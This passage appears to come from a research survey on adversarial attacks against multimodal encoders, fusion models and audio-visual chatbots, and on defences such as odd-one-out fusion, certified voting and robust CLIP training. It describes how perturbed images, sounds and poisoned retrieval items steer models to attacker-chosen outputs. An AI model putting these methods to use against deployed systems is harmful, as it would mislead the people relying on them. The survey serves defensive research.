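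*Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (Dou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents CrossFire, an attack that avoids crossing the gap between text and image embeddings. It uses an image generator to turn the target caption into a picture, then moves the victim picture's embedding towards that picture's embedding. In the paper's tests on ImageNet pictures at 16/255, generated images showed the target 98% of the time, compared with 51% for the earlier attack. For generated text, the figures were 87% and 47%.

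Those figures are for one target, "A huge tiger", and a classifier choosing among ten labels. With the target "A dog is playing ball", where both the dog and the ball had to appear, CrossFire's success fell to 56% for images and 14% for text. Changing the main subject of an output is apparently much easier for an attacker than specifying a whole scene.

*GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, November 2026) examined the gap directly by comparing attacks that reached the same similarity to the target but ended up in different places relative to the image and text clusters. On ImageBind at a similarity of 0.7, keeping the altered embedding near the image cluster raised success from 45% to 56% for captions and from 81% to 90% for generated pictures. Results for searching a set of images were mixed. Sawai and Zhou allowed a budget of 32/255, much larger than usual, and tested ImageBind on 100 images, so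 the caption gain amounts to 11 images. A test of 350 images on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, showed a similar gain, from 44.0% to 57.4%.

Captioning models trained on image embeddings may work best with vectors that resemble them, which may partly explain the result. It can't be the full explanation, because a captioner trained on text embeddings was also easier to fool from the image side (72.0% versus 57.4%). Defenders therefore can't fully predict the damage from similarity to the target or from a test on a single task.

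### One picture for thousands of searches

The modality gap also lets an attacker target many users of a search engine built on a shared space by adding a single picture to its collection. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) altered a picture, within a perturbation budget of 16/255, to move its embedding towards the average embedding of 100 random captions. They then searched a collection of 5,000 images using 25,000 captions as queries. On ImageBind, one altered picture ranked first for more than 21,000 queries, compared with 102 for the unaltered picture that ranked first most often.

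One altered picture can seem relevant to many unrelated searches because captions cluster together and the attack moves the picture towards the middle of the cluster. Its average similarity to captions in general is 0.392, while a real photograph in that collection averages 0.311 with its own caption. When people searched with pictures, a picture altered by the same kind of attack came first only 5.5% of the time, although it was in the top ten for 88% of searches in a collection of 200. Real pictures are already close to one another, so the altered picture has more competition.

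One defence lowers the ranking of any item that matches too many typical searches. Without it, the altered picture ranked first in 85% of searches; with it, the picture ranked first in none. But pictures aimed at a narrow group of related captions still ranked first for 95% of those captions, even though they had not been adjusted to get around the defence.

### Attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect

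All the results so far assume white-box access. When the attacker had only a single substitute model, transfer to the target depended almost entirely on how closely the two models were related. ImageBind's image encoder comes from a version of CLIP with a vision transformer, and Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations made on OpenCLIP's vision transformer fooled ImageBind 100% of the time at 16/255. They fooled AudioCLIP, which comes from a version of CLIP with a ResNet (an older network design), 1% of the time. Perturbations made on ImageBind never fooled either of the two ResNet models. When Zhang and colleagues optimised each perturbation against both types of OpenCLIP model together, it fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90%.

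The AudioCLIP figure refers to a partly trained version that was still close to CLIP. Perturbations did not transfer to the finished model. Further training can therefore move an encoder far enough from the public model it started from that attacks prepared on that model fail, though an attacker with the finished weights would not need to rely on transfer.

Chatbots show the same pattern. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared versions of LLaVA with different image encoders. Attacks transferred well between encoders of the same family and poorly between families, even though every version had the same language model.

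An attacker can also query the target model. Zhang and colleagues did this with Titan, a commercial embedding model from Amazon whose weights are secret. Repeated queries alone fooled it on 15 of 50 pictures (30%). Starting from perturbations prepared on open models raised this to 21 pictures (42%), with about 18,000 queries per picture at a cost of roughly one dollar. The attack can therefore work on a commercial model, but the sample is too small to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from about 29% to 56%.

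As a simple defence, they also tried compressing each picture as a JPEG before encoding it. Compression, which discards fine detail, cut the attack's success rate on ImageBind from 100% to 5%. When they redesigned the attack to account for compression, its success rate returned to 88%. A second defence compared each picture's embedding with those of slightly altered copies, because these embeddings agree much less for attacked pictures than for clean ones. The redesigned attack also removed most of that difference.

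### Six modalities under the same budget

Zhang and colleagues covered images, sound and thermal images. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extended the testing to six modalities and three bind-style encoders: UniBind, ImageBind and LanguageBind. The additional modalities were video, point clouds (objects recorded as sets of points in 3D space) and the output of event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full frames.

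They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker. Their samples were larger, with 1,000 or 2,000 items for most datasets. The table gives accuracy on unaltered inputs and then accuracy under attack with a budget of 2/255.

| Modality | UniBind | ImageBind | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ImageNet) | 82.9% → 4.0% | 73.1% → 3.0% | 75.4% → 7.0% |
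| Video (UCF-101) | 74.3% → 20.3% | Not tested | 71.5% → 0.4% |
| Event camera | 12.7% → 6.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Point clouds | 71.8% → 0.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Thermal images | 72.9% → 8.9% | 80.0% → 17.5% | 80.3% → 21.3% |
| Audio | 70.6% → 7.7% | 57.1% → 6.9% | 94.7% → 10.9% |

Lu tested LanguageBind separately and got similar results. At 4/255, the model's accuracy fell from 74.07% to 2.84% on images and from 42.74% to 0.13% on video.

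Liao and colleagues conclude that non-visual inputs such as audio and point clouds are especially vulnerable, but their figures support this for point clouds and not for audio. UniBind lost 95% of its accuracy on images and 89% on audio, and the other two models also lost a larger share on images than on audio. LanguageBind's weakest modality was video, which is visual.

Some of the less severe results may also reflect the test more than the model. Thermal images had only two possible labels, and Liao and colleagues used only two of the four attacks on them. UniBind's apparent resilience on video is doubtful because its accuracy on a second video dataset fell only from 17.0% at 2/255 to 13.7% at 8/255. Accuracy normally falls towards zero as the perturbation budget grows, so a nearly flat result can mean that the attack failed to find perturbations that would have worked. LanguageBind's accuracy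 on the same dataset was 0.6% at 2/255 and zero at 4/255.

### Whether equal budgets are equally small

The rows of the table would be hard to compare even with a perfect attack, because a budget of 2/255 doesn't mean the same thing for a sound as for a picture.

For small perturbations, the most an attacker can change a model's score is approximately

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|)

where gᵢ measures how strongly the score depends on the i-th input value and d is the number of values. The result depends on how many values the input has and on the units in which the developer stores them. A thermal image with one channel has a third as many values as a colour picture of the same size, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as one reason why thermal images were harder to attack.

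Units make an even bigger difference. Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate in a point cloud of a chair by 2/255, or about 0.008. If the coordinates are in metres, each point can move about 8 millimetres along each axis. If they are in centimetres, it can move less than a tenth of a millimetre. A model that uses centimetres would therefore probably look far more robust, even though the chair is the same. Developers often rescale coordinates to a standard range, which makes results for point clouds comparable with each other but not with results for pictures.

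ImageBind turns a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and Zhang and colleagues perturbed the decibel values in it. AudioCLIP takes the sound wave itself, so they perturbed that. With a budget of 0.005, the attack succeeded for 13% of recordings on ImageBind and 93% on AudioCLIP. These rates don't show how robust the models are relative to each other, because the budget applies to a different quantity in each model and the two perturbations are not comparable in size.

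A fixed budget for a sound wave also does not correspond to a fixed loudness. If the wave runs from −1 to 1, the loudest perturbation within a budget of 0.05 is 26 decibels below the loudest possible sound. Loud music might hide this perturbation, but in a quiet recording it could be louder than the original sound.

The ranking of modalities is therefore unsupported. The main finding still holds because it doesn't depend on comparing modalities. A small numerical change removed most of these models' accuracy on every modality where they had been accurate. Comparing two models on the same modality is also reasonable if both receive the input in the same form. To compare modalities, researchers could use listening and viewing tests to find the point where people start to notice the change, and set each modality's budget there.

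Even a well-chosen budget would cover only attackers who need to preserve a particular recording. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) also considered attackers who can make their own recordings. Such an attacker can, for example, use any sound that people recognise as a gunshot, rather than slightly altering a particular one. Torp et al. attacked public versions of CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound and text, then tested the resulting sounds on a CLAP-style encoder that shares no weights with the attacked models.

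With small perturbations, Torp and colleagues' own method put the attacker's chosen result in the top ten 6.1% of the time, and the method from *Adversarial Illusions* did so 3.8% of the time. Newly generated sounds succeeded 52.0% of the time. Some of these sounds still worked after the researchers played them through a loudspeaker outdoors and recorded them with a phone, with 18–19% success against an audio chatbot. An encoder could pass every audio test that uses small perturbations and still be easy to fool with generated sounds.

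### Newer and commercial models

Most of this evidence concerns models from 2021 to 2024. Sawai and Zhou still used OpenCLIP and ImageBind in their late 2026 experiments. Companies now sell embedding models with a different design, such as Gemini Embedding 2, which processes mixed inputs in one network. Shanbhogue and colleagues compared Gemini Embedding 2 with models from Amazon and Voyage on search benchmarks that measure accuracy on unaltered inputs.

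In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed misleading images in collections of 30,000 items that multimodal chatbots search before answering. Across four embedding models and six chatbots, the attack's end-to-end success rate was 40% to 65%, without access to the models' weights. The images were designed to look plausible while carrying false content, so robustness to small perturbations would not have stopped the attack.

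*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested eight embedding models, some available only through a company's API, and found that attackers could reliably get planted text into search results. That work was mainly about text. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) included embeddings from Gemini and Cohere, but its attack threatens privacy by recovering what an image shows from its embedding and doesn't try to move the embedding toward a target.

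These studies give reasons to doubt that newer commercial models are safe by default. They don't measure how far a small change to a picture or sound can move those models' embeddings, and the figures for ImageBind are no substitute for that measurement. A network that mixes all its inputs might be harder to manipulate through one of them, or it might give an attacker more ways to manipulate it.

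### One modality at a time

The main limitation of these experiments for robustness across all combinations is that the attacker almost always alters only one input. Liao and colleagues tested six modalities, but only one at a time, which covers six of the 63 combinations that remain after the reduction in the previous section. Text served only as a fixed set of labels, so nobody attacked the text encoder.

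Attacking only one input at a time leaves a smaller gap for bind-style encoders than the number of input combinations suggests, because each encoder ignores the other inputs. But it leaves out an attacker who controls both sides of a comparison, such as a picture and the recording that a system checks it against. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, Zhang and colleagues' attack reduced the average angle between a picture and its target from about 85 degrees to 55. If the attacker could also move the target, each embedding would need to turn only 15 degrees for the same reduction, which might require a smaller budget.

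An attacker with full access to the model's weights is the worst case, which is realistic for any product built on a public encoder but not for a secret model. Samples of 100 items are large enough to show that an undefended encoder is vulnerable, because if an attack succeeds on all 100, its true success rate is very likely above 97%. Samples this small are much less useful for ranking attacks whose success rates differ by a few percentage points.

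## Experiments on models that combine several inputs when only some are attacked or missing

The attacks on shared embedding spaces worked on encoders that process only one input. Fusion models combine several inputs, but when researchers began testing them with deliberate attacks around 2021, they found that altering one input is usually enough to mislead a standard fusion model, even when the others are intact. Ideally, the intact inputs would compensate for the altered one. If the pictures and motion in a kitchen video both show someone washing a plate, a corrupted soundtrack shouldn't matter much.

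### How one altered input overrides the others

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* describes tests of models that take three inputs, so that the intact inputs always outnumber the attacked one. On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint, the model identifies the action from images, motion and sound. On KITTI, a driving dataset, it detects cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a camera image and two depth maps. On CMU-MOSI, it predicts the sentiment of film reviews from video, sound and text.

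A standard model that concatenated features from images, motion and sound identified the correct verb in 59.0% of unaltered kitchen clips. Attacking only the images, with changes of at most 8/256 per pixel value, reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Attacks on motion or sound alone were just as damaging. On KITTI, the car detection score fell from 93.5 to between 1.6 and 14.3, depending on the input attacked.

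Averaging the scores of three separate single-input models did no better, with verb accuracy of 0.4% at most under attack. Averaging doesn't limit how much one model can change the result. Suppose the picture model scores "wash" 3 points above "cut" and the motion model scores it 2 points above. If an attack makes the sound model score "cut" 10 points above "wash", "cut" wins by 5 points in total. Giving each model one vote would have produced a two-to-one majority for "wash", but it would have ignored how confident each model was.

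*Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (Tian and Xu, 2021) compared models that take two inputs with models built to take only one. The table gives accuracy on 104 videos of instrument solos and 3,103 clips of everyday activities. The attacks used projected gradient descent.

| Test | Instrument solos | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and sound, no attack | 88.5% | 72.4% |
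| Pictures and sound, sound attacked | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| Pictures only, no attack | 81.7% | 66.1% |
| Pictures and sound, pictures attacked | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Sound only, no attack | 59.6% | 36.0% |

When only the sound was attacked, the model that used both sound and images did far worse than a model that used images alone, even though its images were intact. Adding sound improved accuracy in normal use but also gave the attacker another input to attack.

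Nakano, Zuzak and colleagues, in *Trustworthy and Robust Machine Learning for Multimedia*, found more evidence that a second input can help, in a much simpler setting. They trained small networks on handwritten digits paired with recordings of people saying the same digits. When the attacker altered only the image, networks that also received the recording resisted better than an image-only network. When the attacker could alter both inputs, the networks with sound did worse than the image-only network did under an attack on its image. Sound was the easier input to attack, and a sound-only network fell to about 60% accuracy at the smallest attack budget tested. One likely reason for the milder results is that the inputs are redundant, since a spoken "seven" and a written 7 each identify the digit almost completely.

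The stage at which a network combines its inputs had some effect on robustness, but no stage was best against every attack. Nakano and colleagues compared early fusion, which joins the raw inputs, with intermediate fusion inside the network and late fusion just before the answer. Late fusion resisted attacks on the image best, while intermediate fusion did best against projected gradient descent on the sound. Tian and Xu compared ways of merging features at a single stage. Under a weak, single-step attack on both inputs, the model that joined the features end to end got 16 of 104 videos right (15.4%), and the model that added them together got 4 right (3.9%). A stronger attack reduced the better model's accuracy to zero, so the choice of fusion method is at most a small part of a defence.

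### Training a model to find the odd one out

An attacked input tends to be inconsistent with the intact ones, and a model can learn to detect the inconsistency. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* does this by adding a comparison network and a new fusion layer to an ordinary three-input model.

The encoders keep the weights they learned in ordinary training. The comparison network receives the features of all three inputs and outputs four probabilities, one for an attack on each input and one for no attack. In the fusion layer, four small networks run side by side. One of them uses every input, and each of the others leaves out a different input. The model then adds up their outputs, weighted by the probabilities:

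output = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the fusion results without inputs 1, 2 and 3 respectively, e₄ is the result with all the inputs, and o₁ to o₄ are the probabilities. If the comparison network assigns a probability of 0.90 to an attack on the pictures, the result from the fusion network that excludes the pictures gets 90% of the weight in the output.

At each training step, the researchers ran the model on a clean example and then on three attacked versions, each with one altered input. They computed every attack against the whole model, including the comparison network. The comparison network learned to identify the altered input, and the fusion networks learned to give the right answer despite the alteration. The test attacks were also adaptive, meaning they were designed with full knowledge of the defence.

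The table shows results for naming verbs in EPIC-Kitchens. The last column, for a model that never used the attacked input, indicates what perfect detection would achieve.

| Attacked input | Standard fusion | Odd-one-out fusion | Model without that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 61.5% | – |
| Pictures | 0.1% | 48.0% | 55.8% |
| Motion | 0.2% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Sound | 0.1% | 46.5% | 53.9% |

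The paper reports gains of 7.8–25.2 percentage points on EPIC-Kitchens, 19.7–48.2 on KITTI and 1.6–6.7 on CMU-MOSI over earlier fusion methods that the researchers had also trained on attacked inputs. Compared with undefended fusion, the gains reached 48 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 86 on KITTI. Accuracy on clean EPIC-Kitchens clips hardly changed, and on KITTI only about 3% of the model's parameters needed training on attacked data.

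The comparison network detected attacks best when the inputs carried the same information. On KITTI, where the camera and both depth maps show the same scene, it identified the attacked input 94–98% of the time. On EPIC-Kitchens, it identified the attacked input 73–89% of the time and recognised only 67% of clean clips as clean. Kitchen inputs can disagree even without an attack because they may record different things, such as a running tap and a moving hand.

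The design assumes that the attacker controls only one input. If the attacker alters two of the three, each of the four fusion networks receives at least one altered input, so even a perfect comparison network has no safe choice. The situation is worse if the two altered inputs agree with each other, because a network that has learned to discard the outlier will then tend to discard the only intact input. The paper leaves attacks on several inputs to future work.

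Any comparison method would face some of this difficulty. Suppose an attacker can replace inputs completely, and a model receives a picture of a dog with a recording and a caption of a car. The attacker may have replaced either the picture or the other two inputs. The model receives the same inputs in both cases, so no method can get both right. If the attacker can only make small perturbations, however, the altered picture still shows a dog, and an encoder that resisted the perturbation would still recognize it, no matter how many inputs the attacker had altered. Comparing inputs makes up for fragile encoders only while most of the inputs are intact.

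### When there are only two inputs

With two inputs, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which input to distrust. Tian and Xu therefore tried to make the features harder to corrupt. During training, they pushed apart the sound and picture features of the same clip, which encouraged compact clusters within each input's features. At test time, they replaced each feature vector with a combination of stored vectors from clean clips.

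They also tried the opposite, pulling the two sets of features together, which makes their comparison relevant to shared representations. All the figures are for instrument solos under a single-step attack.

| Training | No attack | Sound attacked | Pictures attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.5% | 51.9% | 45.2% | 15.4% |
| Features pulled together | 89.4% | 52.9% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
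| Features pushed apart | 91.4% | 70.2% | 46.2% | 36.5% |
| Pushed apart, with stored features | 90.4% | 73.1% | 53.9% | 42.3% |

Bringing the modalities' features closer together gave almost no protection when the attacker altered only one input. This is likely because closer features carry more of the same information, which leaves the intact input less to contribute.

The full defence did less well in later tests. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, attacked both inputs at once with projected gradient descent. The defence raised accuracy from 26.8% to 37.6% on Kinetics-Sounds, the activity clips Tian and Xu had used, but lowered it from 43.1% to 24.3% on UCF101, a set of action videos with pictures and motion as inputs.

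Tian and Xu also noticed that a model can look robust by ignoring an input. A model with a defence borrowed from image classification scored 83.7% on clean solos and 81.7% when they attacked the sound. It had learned to rely almost entirely on the pictures, so attacking the sound had little effect, but it was less accurate on clean clips than the undefended model. Ignoring an input in this way can raise a model's average accuracy across attacks. Tian and Xu therefore proposed a score that adds clean accuracy to that average, which penalises the shortcut to some extent.

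### Why models rely on one input

Models often come to rely on one input even when no defence causes it. If one input is easier to learn from, the model soon uses it to get most training examples right. The loss falls, and further training does little to make the model learn from the other inputs. Yang and colleagues worked out how this affects robustness.

They analysed a model that joins the features of two inputs and applies a linear classifier. Its preference for the correct label over the closest wrong one is then a sum:

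lead = c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β

The margin ζ₁ measures how far the features of input 1 lie on the correct side of the boundary between the two labels. The factor c₁ is the weight the classifier gives that margin, and β is a constant. The Lipschitz constant τ₁ limits how quickly the margin can change, so altering input 1 by a length d changes ζ₁ by at most τ₁d. The smallest perturbation that can change the answer to that wrong label then has a length of at least

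(c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²)

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Perturbations of lengths d₁ and d₂ reduce the lead by at most c₁τ₁d₁ + c₂τ₂d₂, which is at most the square root above multiplied by the total length √(d₁² + d₂²). The attacker has to remove the whole lead to change the answer, so the total length must be at least the lead divided by the square root. If the attacker can alter only input 1, the denominator is c₁τ₁.

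The product cτ measures how vulnerable the model is to perturbations of each input, and an input the model prefers tends to have a large c. Suppose a model relies mostly on sound, with c = 4 and τ = 2 for sound, c = 1 and τ = 1 for pictures, both margins equal to 1, and β = 0. The lead is 5. The model is guaranteed to withstand picture perturbations shorter than 5, but sound perturbations only up to 5/8, or about 0.63. Perturbing both inputs lowers the guarantee only slightly, to 0.62.

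Now suppose further training raises the picture margin to 1.5 and sets both weights to 2. The lead is still 5, so the model is no more confident than before, but the guarantee is now 1.25 for sound, 2.5 for pictures and 1.12 for both together. The worst-case guarantee has nearly doubled.

Yang and colleagues turned this calculation into a two-step training method called CRMT. First, they train the model on the task with an added term that enlarges whichever input's margin is smaller. Then they freeze the encoders and adjust the weights on the two inputs to raise the bound. They also constrain the classifier so that changing the weights doesn't disturb the margins.

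On Kinetics-Sounds, the ordinary model relied on sound. An attack of length 1.0 on the sound reduced its accuracy from 64.3% to 11.0%, while an attack of the same length on the pictures reduced it only to 61.6%. CRMT raised accuracy to 32.7% under the sound attack, 68.2% under the picture attack and 75.8% without an attack. Part of the ordinary model's gap between the two attacks may arise because a length of 1.0 is small for a picture, since changing every value of a typical picture by 4/255 already has a length of about 6.

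How much a model relies on each input depends on its encoders and training as well as on the dataset. When Tian and Xu attacked their model on the same collection of clips, attacks on the pictures did more damage than attacks on the sound. A developer therefore can't decide which input to protect by looking at the data alone.

When combined with adversarial training and tested on attacks against both inputs at once, CRMT added 9.5 points on Kinetics-Sounds but half a point or less on the two other datasets. The bound assumes that each encoder sees only its own input, which isn't true of models that use attention to mix the inputs from an early stage. When Yang and colleagues applied CRMT's first training step to such a model, accuracy under attack on both inputs rose only from 32.6% to 34.0%.

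### Measuring each input's vulnerability during training

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, took up the imbalance between inputs without relying on a linear classifier. Their method, VARMAT, measures how vulnerable each input is at every training step. For small perturbations, the most an attacker can raise the loss through one input is roughly the length of the gradient multiplied by the length of the perturbation. They allow perturbations in proportion to the length of each input's features, so their estimate of vulnerability is

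‖gradient of the loss‖ × ‖features‖

A single forward and backward pass gives both values. The researchers first used the estimate to build a stronger attack that puts more of a fixed budget into the most vulnerable input. VARMAT then adds the lengths of the gradients to the training loss. Inputs with larger gradients add more to the loss, so training reduces their influence the most.

VARMAT leaves the length of the features out of the training loss, because a model can make that term small just by shrinking its features. In a version trained with this term, accuracy was high under attacks on the features (75.8%) but fell to about 7% under attacks on the inputs.

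VARMAT was combined with four fast versions of adversarial training and tested on three datasets. The largest gains in accuracy under attack, among many comparisons, were 12.73 points on CMU-MOSEI, a sentiment dataset, 22.21 on UR-FUNNY, a humor-detection dataset, and 11.19 on AVMNIST, which pairs images with audio. On AVMNIST, accuracy under attack rose from 1.6% to 12.7%, which is still too low for most practical purposes, and clean accuracy fell from 67.7% to 62.2%. On UR-FUNNY, accuracy under attack rose from 35.8% to 58.0%. This gain is less impressive than it looks because the dataset has two equally common answers, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50% under any attack.

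A more serious limitation is that these attacks altered the features and not the original pictures, sound or words. This makes different types of input easier to compare, but a real attacker can affect the features only by changing what goes into the encoder. In a separate test that attacked the inputs themselves, accuracy with VARMAT ranged from 9.6% to 53.7%, depending on which version of adversarial training it was combined with. Accuracy was lowest with the version that had produced the 12.73-point gain.

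Zhang and colleagues also tried attacking only the most vulnerable input during training. When the test attack covered every input, this did worse than VARMAT with all four versions. With three of the four, it also did worse than training against attacks on all inputs. Knowing which input is weakest is useful, but training only against attacks on that input is risky.

### A guarantee when every input is altered

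MMCert, discussed with the mathematical results, proves that certain attacks on all the inputs at once will fail if they stay within a separate budget for each input. When a model takes two inputs and both are present, the guarantee therefore also covers attacks on only one of them.

Wang and colleagues keep a small random sample of each input, discard the rest, and ask the model for an answer. They repeat this many times and take the most common answer. If an attacker has altered only a few video frames, most of the samples won't contain any of them. Let q be the share of possible samples that contain nothing altered. The attacker can change at most a share 1 − q of the votes, and each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the answer is safe if

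winner's share − runner-up's share ≥ 2(1 − q)

Wang and colleagues tested emotion recognition on clips with 108 video frames and 79,380 audio values each, keeping 5 frames and 1,000 audio values per sample. If an attacker alters 8 frames and 8 audio values, 68% of the video samples and 90% of the audio samples are clean. Both are therefore clean with probability q = 0.61, so the winner needs a lead of 0.78. Under this attack, their method guaranteed the correct answer for more than 40% of clips. An earlier method for single inputs, which they adapted to two, guaranteed it for none.

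MMCert's figure also fell to zero at 10 alterations to each input, where the formula requires a lead of 0.93. Wang and colleagues used 100 samples per clip. Even if all 100 agree, the winner's true share is only guaranteed to be at least 0.91 at their confidence level, which is too low to guarantee that lead. More samples would remove this obstacle but extend the guarantee only slightly, because at 12 alterations more than half of all samples contain something altered, and no number of votes is enough.

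The guarantee requires 100 runs of the model for every clip. Each run uses under 5% of the frames and little more than 1% of the sound, so the model has to learn to work from such fragments. The guarantee improves when less is sampled from the input that the attacker can alter most, provided the model can still perform its task.

Unlike most of the other attacks described here, the attacks covered by MMCert's guarantee change only a few elements, but by any amount. The guarantee does not cover a perturbation of 1/255 to every pixel, which nobody would notice, because it alters every frame. MMCert would therefore be better suited to a system where an attacker can corrupt a few frames than to one where the attacker supplies the whole recording.

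### Attacks through the soundtrack of newer models

The defences so far are for models with a fixed task, such as choosing a label. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing only the sound could mislead models that answer written questions about a video using its images and soundtrack. They had full access to the models. They computed a single ten-second sound and added it to the soundtrack of every clip, repeating it as often as needed.

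Their main target was VideoLLaMA2, an open model that answered 95.6% of questions correctly on AVQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday videos. They designed the added sound to achieve each of six aims separately, then all six together. The table shows the success rates for some of these attacks and the energy of the added sound relative to the original.

| Aim of the added sound | Noise energy relative to the original | Attack success rate |
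|---|---|---|
| Move the embedding of the sound | 1.5 times | 89.1% |
| Draw more attention to the sound | 0.9 times | 56.2% |
| Draw attention away from the pictures | 1.3 times | 18.7% |
| Make the correct answer less likely | 14 times | 10.3% |
| All six aims together | 4.2 times | 96.0% |

The attacks add loud noise to the soundtrack. In the most successful one, the noise carries four times as much energy as the original soundtrack. The limits on the added noise ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 is the loudest possible sound. Loudness doesn't explain the results, because the noisiest attack in the table was the least successful. The differences partly reflect how long each attack was trained. With more training, the attack that aimed to make the correct answer less likely reached 93% success.

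VideoLLaMA2 did the opposite of odd-one-out fusion. Under the combined attack, its average attention to the sound roughly tripled, while its attention to the intact pictures fell slightly. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 85%, compared with 93% on the clean inputs.

The attack's success depended heavily on the material and the model. The sound that succeeded 96.0% of the time on AVQA succeeded only 13.8% of the time on Music-AVQA, which asks about musical performances. A sound prepared on Music-AVQA succeeded there 89.1% of the time, so music itself doesn't protect the model.

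Attacks succeeded much less often on two newer omni-modal models, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. Attacks prepared directly on these models succeeded about 5% and 4% of the time, but they used the objective that had been least effective on VideoLLaMA2. After an attack on the Qwen 3 Omni encoder, the altered sounds had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the originals, compared with 0.50 for VideoLLaMA2. The newer encoder may be more robust, or the attack may have failed to find effective changes to the sounds. Hussain and colleagues report no result that distinguishes these explanations.

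### When an input is missing

In *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning*, McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied how well models cope when their inputs differ from those used in training, for example because a camera fails or a video has no soundtrack. The study did not include an attacker. They first trained encoders on unlabelled videos with pictures, sound and titles. They then trained the model to recognise sound events using some of these inputs and tested it on every possible combination. To measure robustness, they took the worst test score for each training combination and averaged these scores.

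Two changes to the usual training improved the worst-case score on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds. In the first, self-distillation, the model labels videos using the inputs it has learned the task from, then learns to give the same labels from the other inputs. The second takes a weighted average of the resulting model's weights and those of a model whose encoders were left unchanged. Ordinary training gave a worst-case score of 13.8. Self-distillation raised it to 21.9, and averaging the weights then raised it to 22.8. Training on about a hundred times as many labelled videos reached only 18.2.

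McKinzie and colleagues report improvements of 1.5-fold to 4-fold across three datasets. On AudioSet, most of the gain came from tests on inputs that the model hadn't used when learning the task. The worst-case score rose from 13.0 to 24.3 when the test inputs were completely different from the training inputs, but only from 23.6 to 24.1 when some of the training inputs were missing. The changes therefore help much more when a developer adds a new sensor than when an existing one breaks.

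Yang and colleagues measured robustness on Kinetics-Sounds in two tests, one with the sound removed and one with it attacked. Gradient Blending, an earlier method, helps a model learn from each input separately.

| Training | Sound missing | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.0% | 11.0% |
| Gradient Blending | 43.0% | 15.7% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2% | 36.9% |
| CRMT | 59.1% | 32.7% |
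| CRMT with adversarial training | 62.6% | 46.4% |

Gradient Blending added 20 points when the sound was missing but fewer than 5 when it was attacked. Adversarial training added 3 points when the sound was missing and 26 when it was attacked.

A model that copes with a missing input can still fail when that input is attacked. Suppose a model decides between "dog" and "car" by adding a score from the pictures to a score from the sound, and a positive total means "dog". For a clip of a dog, the pictures give +2 and the sound gives +1. If the sound is missing, its score is 0 and the total is +2, so the model is right. If an attacker changes the sound's score to −3, the total is −1 and the model is wrong. Training with missing sound teaches the model to cope with a score of 0, but it doesn't limit how negative the score can become.

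Conversely, a model can withstand an attack on one input but fail when that input is missing. Suppose the pictures give −0.5 and the sound gives +2, and after adversarial training an attack can lower the sound's score only to +1. The total under attack is still +0.5, so the model gets the clip right, but without the sound the total is −0.5 and it gets the clip wrong.

The two abilities do depend on each other in a system that detects and discards attacked inputs, because the model must then work without them. With perfect detection, the ordinary model in the table would improve only from 11.0% to 23.0%, while the CRMT model would improve from 32.7% to 59.1%. Such a system may also let an attacker who can't change the answer directly make an input look suspicious, so that the model discards its best evidence.

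## Training experiments that try to make shared encoders robust

A system built on a shared embedding space often has only one input, so its encoder has to resist an attack by itself, whereas a fusion model can sometimes compare its inputs and discard one that disagrees with the others. Since 2022, researchers have tried to train encoders to resist attacks, first for images and later for audio, video and thermal images.

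### Matching attacked pictures to the right words

Ordinary adversarial training works badly on CLIP. It teaches the image encoder to sort attacked pictures into a fixed set of classes. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), this breaks the match between pictures and text that lets CLIP recognise things nobody trained it to label. TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, was the first method to keep the text in the training. For a picture x, it minimises

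max over z of −log [ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t⁺))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))) ]

Here z is any altered version of x within the budget, φ is the image encoder and ψ is the text encoder. Each caption tₖ names one class in the training set, in the form "A photo of a dog", and t⁺ is the correct caption. The image encoder learns to keep the correct caption as the best match even under the most harmful alteration, while the text encoder stays fixed. The loss is much like CLIP's contrastive loss, apart from the attack and the fixed list of captions.

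Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in TeCoA. The captions cover only the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so training can distort the embeddings of anything outside those classes. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the embeddings. If training doubled the length of every image embedding, the loss would stay the same, but LLaVA does not normalize the embeddings and would receive inputs twice as large as those it was trained on.

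### Pulling embeddings back to where they were

FARE, whose inequality appeared among the mathematical results, drops the captions altogether. Its loss is

max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ_Org(x)‖²

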